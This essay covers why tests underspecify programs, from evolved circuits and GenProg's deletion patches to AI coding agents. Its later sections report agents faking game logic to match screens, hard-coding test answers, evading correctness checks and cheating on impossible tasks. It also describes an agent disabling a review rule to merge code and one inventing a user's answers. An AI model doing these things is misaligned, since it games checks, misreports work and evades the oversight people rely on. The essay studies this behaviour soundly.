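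A 10 kHz wave is high for 50 microseconds in each cycle, and a 1 kHz wave for 500. After one short pulse, the output went high, as it would for the 10 kHz tone. More short pulses left it high, and a single long pulse switched it back to low. The circuit responded less than 200 nanoseconds after the end of each pulse. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after each pulse.

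This is an extra capability, the first of the five kinds of unintended functionality, but it can't be removed separately because the required behaviour and the unrequested one come from the same mechanism. The circuit distinguishes the tones by the width of each pulse. The specification was in terms of frequency, which determines pulse width in a square wave with equal high and low periods. Other waves can have the same frequency but different pulse widths, so one that repeated 1,000 times a second but stayed high for only 50 microseconds each time would presumably produce the output for 10 kHz.

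Whether that matters depends on how the circuit is used. Thompson had suggested that a circuit like this could decode data sent down a telephone line as two tones. On a silent line, one click of interference could set the output high until a long pulse arrived. This would not affect a receiver that ignored the output between messages, but a receiver that treated any high output as the start of a message could mistake the click for one, even though the circuit had passed every test for the two tones.

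### What happens during the pulse

The discovery also made the circuit more puzzling. Something has to keep track of how long the input has been high, and the natural guess was that signals were circulating in the feedback loops. Thompson and Layzell looked for them in several ways:

| Tactic | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawing the cells as ordinary logic gates | While the input is high, the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three sections are cut off. Both sections settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds |
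| Measuring internal signals | No activity in any feedback loop during a pulse, although some measurements disturbed the circuit or stopped it working |
| Building a detector for very brief signals out of two spare cells | Nothing detected during a pulse |
| Monitoring power consumption | It fell to its idle level during a pulse |
| Computer simulation | The simulated circuit settled about as quickly as the real one, but never managed the task |
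| Rebuilding the circuit from separate chips | The copy also failed at the task, and showed no activity during a pulse |

The circuit was inactive for almost the whole pulse, yet its output afterwards depended on how long the pulse had lasted. The simulation and the rebuilt copy had the same logic as the original but failed to do the task, so the original must have relied on some physical property of the chip.

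The evolutionary record supported this. Thompson and Layzell found the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have affected the logic, such as where a cell took an input it didn't use.

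From all this, Thompson and Layzell worked out most of the process. When a pulse ends, the first section of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to how long the pulse was. The other two sections turn that difference into a steady high or low output. They depend on precise delays in the signals from the first section. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the paths of those signals. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays in a simulation of this stage, the effect was similar to clamping those cells. The cells that the retellings present as the main mystery therefore seem to do fine tuning. Damn Interesting states that they most likely acted through magnetic fields, which was one of Thompson's early suggestions, but the later analysis did not confirm it.

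The explanation is missing its first step, because Thompson and Layzell could not find what makes the first section start differently after a long pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, heat from the circuit itself, and metastability, a condition in which a logic element hovers between its two states. Their best guess was that a tiny unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

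### An engineering answer without a full explanation

Some simple circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, with no outside cause. A search that spends five seconds on each test cannot reject them, and a longer test would help only if it lasted until the behaviour changed. In Thompson's circuit, however, the logic returns to a fixed, stable state every time the input goes high, which happens at least a thousand times a second while a tone is playing, so an odd internal state has no time to build up. Thompson and Layzell concluded that failures of this kind were highly unlikely.

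That conclusion qualifies a common lesson from the experiment. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a trade-press article, argues that a circuit people cannot fully understand is hard or even impossible to fully verify. Thompson and Layzell did not fully understand the circuit, but they understood the part they needed to answer their question. A question about ageing would have been harder, because nobody knows which property of the chip registers the length of the pulse, or how that property would change after ten years of use.

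It is also unclear how far the two specialists' success in analysing the circuit would extend to larger systems. The circuit had 32 working cells, one input and one output, and they could measure the chip directly, yet they did not explain its central timing mechanism. The circuit's dependence on stray physical effects is less of a concern for ordinary software, because digital hardware is built to suppress such effects.

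Other researchers have had little chance to check the result. Xilinx, the manufacturer, discontinued the chip soon afterwards. Xilinx had published what each of the chip's configuration bits did, which was unusual, and later manufacturers mostly kept this information secret. Whitley and colleagues could resume such experiments only because others had worked out what the configuration bits did on a different chip, and in 2021 they were still trying to recreate the tone circuit.

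## Why many different programs meet the same requirements

Thompson's fitness function covered only continuous tones. A circuit that told the tones apart but ignored single pulses would have scored just as well, so the search had no reason to prefer a circuit with the pulse response or one without it. The same reasoning applies to any search that scores programs on tests:

1. Tests fix what a program must do in some of the situations it may meet.
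2. Many programs do the same thing in those situations and different things elsewhere.
3. A search that scores only the tested behaviour may keep any of these programs.
4. So nobody has chosen what the resulting program does elsewhere.

A fuller specification, such as the leap-year rule, may define what the program should do on inputs the tests don't cover, but a genetic algorithm never uses it. How much this matters depends on how many programs pass the tests and which of them a search tends to find.

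### Counting what the tests leave open

A program that reads four binary digits and answers yes or no has 16 possible inputs. Each input has two possible answers, so such programs can compute 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different functions. Suppose the specification requires a yes when the number of ones is odd, and the tests check 10 of the 16 inputs. Each test halves the number of functions that remain, because half of them give the wrong answer to it. After ten tests, 2⁶ = 64 remain. Only one of the 64 is right on all six untested inputs. Six are wrong on one of those inputs, 20 are wrong on three, and one is wrong on all six. Testing 15 inputs would still leave two functions.

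In many programming languages, an ordinary whole number takes up 32 bits, so a program that reads one has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible inputs. A million tests, each on a different input, cover about one input in 4,300. If the program answers only yes or no, 2 to the power of 4,293,967,296 different functions would pass all of those tests. That number has about 1.29 billion digits, and so does the number of possible functions before any testing.

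Every function has an unlimited number of programs that compute it. For example, a program that also saves each input to a file computes the same function as one that doesn't. The specification may also leave some inputs out. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that must return the smallest of three numbers. One version compares the numbers with each other, and another sorts them and returns the first. Both are correct, but given the four numbers 3, 4, 5 and 1, the first version returns 3 and the second returns 1. The second may also leave the caller's list in a new order, which the specification neither requires nor forbids.

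### Search does not pick at random

If a search picked one of the 64 functions at random, its answers on the six untested inputs would be no better than coin tosses. Real searches usually do much better. A program that reports whether the number of ones is odd can be very short, but making exceptions for three particular inputs takes extra code, so a search that favours short programs will find the intended function far more often than one time in 64. Language models tend to produce code like the code people write, and people mostly write programs for sensible rules.

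A preference for short or familiar programs is a good reason not to conclude, from the number of programs that pass the tests, that untested behaviour will mostly be wrong. It is weaker evidence that anyone chose that behaviour, because the preference is not part of the requirements and can favour a wrong program. The four leap-year tests covered 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. A program that answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 8 passes all four and is much shorter than the real rule, but it gets about half of all leap years wrong, including 2028.

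A language model would be unlikely to make that mistake, since the real rule appears many times in its training data. Mistakes are more likely when the requester wants something unusual. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three language models the same programming task repeatedly and checked whether the resulting programs behaved differently. One task asked for the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. On three standard sets of tasks, the models consistently produced a single wrong behaviour in about 3%, 11% and 32% of cases. Some of these were presumably ordinary mistakes on hard problems. Deliberately making the descriptions in the second set vaguer raised the rate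 from about 10% to over 50% in some versions.

Those results make the objection less reassuring. A requester who asks five times and gets five programs that agree might conclude that the request was clear, even though it left a gap that the model habitually fills in the same way.

### Neutral changes

The count covers every possible function, and most of those are nothing like a program anyone would write. Schulte and colleagues came closer to practice by measuring what share of small random changes to working software are neutral, meaning that they leave all its test results the same. They deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, which had 23,151 tests and more than 150,000 lines in total.

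The dissertation *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution* reports that 36.8% of code changes were neutral on average, meaning the changed program still passed its tests. The figure for the least tolerant program was 21.2%. To avoid inflating these figures, the experiments changed only code that the tests ran and counted any variant that failed to compile or ran for too long as a failure. The source-level experiments also discarded variants that compiled to identical machine instructions.

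Poor tests are part of the explanation. For 14 ordinary open-source programs, whose tests ran about 38% of the code on average, 43.7% of changes were neutral. The figure was 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests ran all of the code, and 29.8% for four programs with tests that researchers had built up over several years. Better tests caught more changes, but about a quarter still passed even the best tests.

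In mutation testing, engineers make random changes to a program to find out how good its tests are. If the changed program still passes, they usually take this as a sign of a missing test. Schulte and colleagues object that some of these passing, or neutral, variants are valid alternatives, and that a test suite strict enough to reject them all would demand more than the specification does. They inspected 35 neutral variants of a sorting program by hand. Twelve printed different whitespace, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did redundant work. The other seven were also harmless, for example because the changed code never ran.

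Variants that pass the same tests can still differ in ways that matter. In another experiment, the researchers planted bugs in 11 programs, withheld the tests that would reveal the bugs, and generated 5,000 neutral variants. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed the withheld test because a random change had removed the bug. The search did not select for these fixes, and a random change could equally have added a fault that none of the tests covered.

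Neutral changes also accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines, the researchers made successive changes, keeping only variants that still passed every test, until they had programs 250 edits away from the original. A search can therefore change a program a great deal without changing its score.

### Introns and bloat

Evolved programs also accumulate junk code as they change. Early researchers in genetic programming called it "introns", after the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein. The resulting growth in program size became known as bloat, and Timmis and colleagues report that it occurred throughout the field.

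One explanation is that junk code protects a program's offspring, and the 250-step experiment fits this. The researchers gave no reward for length or resistance to damage, but both increased. At each step they filled the next population with the first 100 neutral variants they found, and programs that tolerated more changes produced such variants faster. When they excluded variants longer than the original, resistance still rose slightly, so programs can gain some protection without growing.

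A second possible explanation is that long programs greatly outnumber short ones with the same score. Useless instructions can be added at many places in a program without changing its behaviour, but a compact program has few instructions it can lose. A search that drifts among programs with the same score will therefore tend to find longer ones, even if length gives no advantage. This also weakens the argument that search favours short programs, since genetic programming without a length limit tends to produce longer ones.

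Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, describes an extreme case in which two researchers evolved a program to print a short greeting. The program printed the greeting, but its code continued with random characters, including unmatched brackets. The extra characters evidently did no harm in the experiment, though an interpreter that checked all the code before running it would presumably have rejected the program. Yampolskiy used the example to argue that nobody had evolved substantial software from scratch. Language models have since changed what search can produce, but in 2018 evolution was more promising for altering software that people had already written.

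### GenProg and Kali

GenProg was the best-known system for repairing programs by evolution. It starts with a program that fails at least one validation test, then copies, moves and deletes existing statements until it finds a version that passes them all. It once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real programs for about $8 each.

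Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind that result. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every validation test, and correct if it removed the defect. GenProg was supposed to accept only patches that passed the tests, so all 414 should have been plausible, but only 110 were.

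The trouble was in the software that ran the tests. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore make the script crash or stop early, and GenProg could record either outcome as a success.

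Correcting these mistakes left 18 defects with at least one plausible patch. Only two had a correct one. The researchers found similar results for two related systems, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries changes in a fixed order:

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
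| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | none (new system) | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues built Kali after noticing that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches had the same effect as removing functionality. Kali can do little more than delete code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. It did at least as well as the three more elaborate systems, which suggests that their extra complexity contributed almost nothing on these defects.

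Deletion worked because the tests were incomplete. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the failing test pass and broke nothing that the tests could detect. Some of the resulting programs could no longer do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing a non-empty file. A preference for simple changes made this problem worse, since deletion is one of the simplest changes possible.

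Some patches created security holes. Libtiff contained a check against numbers too large for the computer to store, but it sometimes rejected valid input. One test exposed this fault, and no test required the check to reject anything. The patches removed the check altogether, which brought back a known vulnerability that had let a remote attacker run code of their choice. A patch for another program removed an overcautious check that had been preventing a buffer overflow, in which data spills into neighbouring memory. In both cases the programs' developers knew what the check was for, but no test covered that purpose.

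The researchers then asked whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran all the searches that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, but these were also wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to expose them, GenProg found no patches.

Stronger tests had ruled out the incorrect patches, but GenProg still did not find correct ones. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. GenProg could reuse only statements already in the program, so it may have been unable to produce a correct patch for most defects. Its fitness function also gave the search little guidance, because usually only one test failed at the start and a candidate either passed that test or scored no better than the original program.

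The study has limits. It classed 36 of the 105 "defects" as deliberate changes to what a program did, not bugs, and it predicted that deletion would work less well with more thorough tests. Its main point has lasted, though, and in 2025 the study received an award for influential papers from the conference that had published it. In a talk that year with the same title, Long recalled that the project had started as a new repair method and reviewers' feedback had turned it into a study of why passing tests isn't enough.

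### What later repair research found

Researchers soon measured how many wrong patches pass the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of this and related questions. In one of them, Long and Rinard examined the patches that two successors to GenProg could generate, and found that wrong patches that passed all the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems try more kinds of change made more correct patches possible, but it also added so many wrong ones that a search that stopped at an early patch that passed the tests could end up with fewer correct repairs.

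In another study from the review, Smith and colleagues used held-out tests to judge repairs to small programs. Validating the repairs with more thorough tests improved their results on the held-out tests. Repairs by novice programmers also passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones, much as the programs by Regehr's students did.

Language models have made program repair far more capable, but their fixes can still pass the available tests and be wrong. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had two models write both a fix and a test for each of 449 problems in real Python projects. Among the fixes that passed the model's own test, 21.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% from GPT-4o failed the developers' hidden tests. The models then revised the fixes and tests in cases where the fix had failed the model's test. With Claude, 22 more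 fixes passed after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests.

Wrong fixes now look more sensible than deleting a feature. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a program that failed when copying an empty data series. Claude added a special case for empty series and kept the unsuitable copying method for all others. The tests passed, but the program still didn't copy a series the way its developers intended.

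Adding tests later helps, but the new tests need checking too. One project that Wu and colleagues review strengthened the tests for a set of 500 programming problems, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed before. The researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the problems, because those tests required details of the developers' own fix that the problem didn't call for. In another project, reviewers looked at 77 fixes that behaved differently from the developers' version on some input. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. In many of those cases, the written problem seems not to have specified what the program should do.

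### Networks with the same score

A comparable problem in machine learning is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out tests. Held-out tests often expose bad candidates in program repair, but they usually don't expose bad models in machine learning, because researchers normally take the held-out examples from the same source as the training data.

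The paper's simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers: β, roughly the number of people each infectious person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. If β is 0.5 and D is 4, the rate is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a day. If β is 0.35 and D is 10, the rate is 0.35 − 0.1, which is also 0.25. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 36% with the second. More extreme pairs in the paper give peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair the computer returns depends on the value of D where it happens to start its search.

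A neural network has far more unknown numbers, so the researchers, most of them at Google, tested for underspecification by experiment. They trained the same kind of network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They confirmed that the networks scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out examples, then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that matters in use but that the ordinary score doesn't measure.

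One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs. Another used 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which all began from the same earlier training and differed only in the final stage. The stress tests included badly degraded photographs and a collection called ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points:

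| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies had almost the same scores on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the spread of scores for ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as wide. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to its score on the degraded ones. Copies with similar scores can also disagree about individual photographs. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 16% of ordinary photographs and about half of those in ObjectNet. BiT, a larger network with more training, reduced these figures to 6% and 25%.

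Comparing copies of a network trained on the same data helps to identify why it fails. One possible cause is a misleading clue in the data. One skin-cancer network, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious patches of skin. If using such a clue improves performance in training, every copy should learn to use it. When the copies behave differently, the data were compatible with more than one behavior.

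The researchers found the same thing with a language model called BERT. They trained 100 versions of it to judge how similar two sentences are, and the versions matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

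The medical results were more mixed. Ten networks that detected eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type that was not in their training data, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. For ten networks that classified skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the paper found good evidence of a real difference for only one type.

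More recent work has found similarly large differences. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about half of cases. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 training runs that differed only in their seed. Their final losses were within 5% of each other, but after further training on a new task, the best run generalised 7.2 times as well as the worst. Repeating only the further training with different seeds rarely turned a good run into a bad one, so most of the difference was already present when the losses were similar.

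Scale seems to narrow the range in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models trained with different seeds disagreed about which word comes next. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also came to agree faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, which they have fewer examples to learn from.

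## Code that AI agents write to pass tests

A bad fix of a few lines is easy to inspect, but AI agents now write programs too long for anyone to read in full, and tests are often the main check on them. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a contest in which agents port the game NetHack from C to JavaScript. Two entries, Xeophon and Lockwo, draw the same screens when a pony kills a zombie, but only Lockwo's code computes the fight.

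### The pony and the zombie

The contest scores each entry on 88 recorded games. The organisers published half and kept the rest secret. Each recording is a fixed sequence of key presses. After each key press, the entry should draw the same grid of text characters as the original game, about 22,000 screens in all. The scoring software also tracks calls to the random number generator, so that every dice roll matches the original.

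In one published game, a saddled pony bites a kobold zombie and the zombie disappears. Lockwo handles this with a general function for one monster attacking another. It rolls the damage, subtracts it from the defender's hit points, and removes the defender if it has none left. Another function then makes the winner stronger. Xeophon has a special case only for a saddled pony. The code rolls for damage and discards the result, prints that the zombie is destroyed, makes and discards a second roll, and deletes the zombie from the list of monsters. The discarded rolls keep the port in step with the original, because leaving one out would shift every later roll.

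The screens match, but the state of the game behind them doesn't:

| After the fight | Original game | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points (current/maximum) | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/7 |
| Zombie's hit points | killed at 0/2 | killed at 0/2 | removed at 2/2 |

Xeophon's zombie disappears while still at full health. Xeophon's pony never gains the extra hit point, so it could later die in a fight that the original pony would survive.

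The secret games can expose faults like this. Xeophon's score was nearly perfect on the published games but far lower on the secret ones. Lockwo's score was much lower than Xeophon's on the published games but fell far less on the secret ones. Even so, Xeophon led the contest's agent category on 14 July 2026, and Lockwo was fourth.

Any reviewer would reject the pony code, but they would have to find it first. NetHack has 442,901 lines of code. In five weeks Xeophon, an agent that Florian Brand runs using OpenAI's Codex, produced about 130,000 lines of JavaScript that are still in the program, or roughly 3,500 for each day it was active. Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, compares understanding the port to understanding a neural network. A programmer can read any line of the port, which is ordinary JavaScript, but there are too many lines for anyone to understand the whole.

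### Comparing hidden state

Owen Lockwood, who built Lockwo, first made more of the game visible to the agent by adding code to the original C program that recorded hidden facts after every key press, including each monster's position, hit points, tameness and fear. The JavaScript port recorded the same facts. A third program compared the two records, stopped at the first disagreement, and reported the step, the monster, the fact that differed, both values and the nearby place in the C code.

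With this tool, a faked fight no longer passes. The comparison would have failed Xeophon's code when the zombie disappeared and pointed the agent to the C function that handles the damage. In one secret game, Xeophon's code put a creature called a grid bug three squares from its proper position. The creature stayed in the dark for sixty key presses, so the screens didn't show the error. Lockwo's code had it on the right square throughout.

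Comparing two entries does not isolate the effect of the instrumentation, because Lockwood also organised the agent's work around individual C functions, attached the source code for each, and rejected any change that made earlier results worse. Any of these may have helped as much as the instrumentation did.

The comparison is also a test, with a larger output to match. An agent could pass it by writing another special case that gives the pony its extra hit point, but faking gets harder as more facts are recorded, and at some point simulating the fight is less work. The comparison doesn't check facts that Lockwood didn't record. It also requires a working original, so someone writing a new program would need another source for the correct hidden values.

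### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often agents pass the tests they can see but fail others. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a data format, about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, an agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 validation tests, and revises its program repeatedly. The researchers then run an average of 93 held-out tests.

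The two sets differ in a particular way. Validation tests check one feature at a time, and held-out tests combine features. For a database, the validation tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, and a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

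Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of validation tests that the program passes, and s_test is the share of held-out tests it passes. One agent's database passed 100% of the validation tests and 35% of the held-out tests, so Δ was 65 percentage points.

Almost every agent came close to a full score on the validation tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad. The gaps varied widely, and the largest were on long tasks. In a linear fit, the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, while some reached 100 on tasks over 25,000. But length predicts the gap poorly for any particular task, since it accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

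Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

The most extreme program came from a task to write a compiler for C. An agent ran the published test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a table 2,900 lines long. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved answer. An earlier attempt in the same run had been a genuine compiler:

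| Candidate | Lines | Validation tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

The software around the agent kept several candidates and chose among them by validation score, so it selected the lookup table. The same thing could happen with an agent that wasn't trying to cheat, because a single bad candidate with a high score is enough to make this kind of selection rule fail.

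Better validation tests had mixed effects. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can make things worse when the work is too hard.

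### Evolution with a language model

AIDE, the system that chose the lookup table, searches a tree of candidate programs. Other systems are closer to a genetic algorithm, with a language model in place of random mutation. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which serves as the fitness function. AlphaEvolve shows earlier candidates and their scores to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes. It then scores the results and stores the promising ones for later rounds. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires. OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve have since used the same approach.

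Matrix multiplication suits this kind of search because an evaluator can check exactly whether a proposed method is correct, as a proof checker can. Measuring a program's speed is less certain. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented a system that evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and reported that some were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Soon after the announcement, outside programmers found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana acknowledged that some kernels had avoided the check for correct output through a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory.

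An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench suggests that milder versions of this problem are common. Agents optimised 43 kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then put each kernel into a full training run and measured whether the run became faster. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but the full run was not. The study also tested ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, using a larger set of examples as the second measure. In 46.8% of those cases, the result improved on the first measure but not on the larger set.

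The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of the search, and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers suggest that agents find most of the legitimate improvements early, so later steps increasingly select for quirks of the measurement.

The paper labels all of these cases reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its score without achieving the real aim. Some deserve the name, such as kernels that switched off a calculation needed for training. But a kernel can also be faster on its own and make no difference to a training run that spends little time on it. An engineer given only the kernel's own speed as a target might have written the same code in good faith.

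The researchers also showed the agent the history of its attempts and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Doing this after each improvement in score lowered the rate of exploitation from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other problems. An agent's own review can't be relied on if the agent is still trying to raise the same score.

### Gaming or incomplete work

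SpecBench sorted a sample of programs by what had gone wrong and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, or from unusual inputs that the program didn't handle. The database that scored 35% had a separate piece of code for each feature, and the part that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate. These case studies support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that a positive Δ, which it calls the reward hacking gap, reflects gaming.

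Two other results also suggest that the gap mostly measures a lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, and showing agents the harder tests often failed to help. A small gap doesn't prove that the code is good, either. Some of the C compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests.

The researchers also ran their tests on the C compiler that Carlini's parallel agents wrote, which had never been part of SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the validation tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It compiled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it also accepted programs that a C compiler must reject, such as one that calls a function with three arguments when the function takes two. The agents had developed the compiler against a large set of tests used for GCC, all of them valid programs, so nobody had tested what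 it did with invalid ones. Nothing about the compiler suggests cheating. Half of the 299 held-out tests came from the same GCC set, so they weren't really held out for this compiler, and the true gap is probably larger than 14.5 points.

The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in late 2025 that an evaluation stops measuring what it should whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The distinction matters similarly little to someone deciding whether to trust a program. But it does affect the remedy, because using a better model may help an agent that lacks skill but make one that exploits its tests more skilful at doing so.

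A cleaner way to detect gaming is to set a task with no honest solution. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any model that passed must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more, the opposite of the trend in SpecBench. The two results are consistent if SpecBench mostly measures skill and the impossible tasks measure willingness to cheat. A newer model can also be less willing to cheat than its predecessors. On one set of impossible problems, Anthropic reported a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 45% for earlier Opus models.

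Blatant exploits are the easiest to expose. A lookup table, for example, fails on any program that isn't in it. Code like Xeophon's is harder to expose because it mixes general rules with faked results, and testing it on a few new games may not run the faked parts.

### How often agents cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews the runs behind its scores, so it can separate cheating from poor work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, at least 16% of the apparently successful runs were illegitimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in these runs. It adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to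 appear to have finished it.

The 16% is the share of successes in which agents cheated, not the share of all attempts. It is a minimum, because reviewers can miss a well-hidden exploit.

Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and METR detected cheating at the highest rate it had recorded for a public model.

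All of these are tests that evaluators designed, and people who use coding agents at work may ask for easier things or watch more closely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organisation Transluce, looked at 8,600 real sessions. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. A language model judged each session against a detailed set of rules, and a second model challenged every case that the first had rated severe. Transluce looked for two behaviours:

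| Behaviour | Share of SWE-chat sessions with a severe case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a check on the agent's work without permission | 1.9% | The agent switched off the rule that required a review, merged its code, and switched the rule back on |
| Claiming more success than the evidence supports | 1.8% | After sixteen questions to the user came back blank, the agent invented the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions |

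Milder cases of the second behaviour were much more common, in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own.

The rates are hard to generalize to a company that requires review of every change. One user's sessions account for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written detailed rules that agents could break. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to evade. The judge also had only the session record, not the whole program, so it couldn't always assess how much a skipped test mattered.

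Transluce counted misbehaviour by agents, not unrequested functions in the code they wrote. The misbehaviour is relevant here because people who stop reading code depend on the tests and on the agent's account of them. In one session, an agent proposed to resolve type errors by configuring the type checker to skip the test files, so the check would have passed even if the errors were still there.

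### The Bun port

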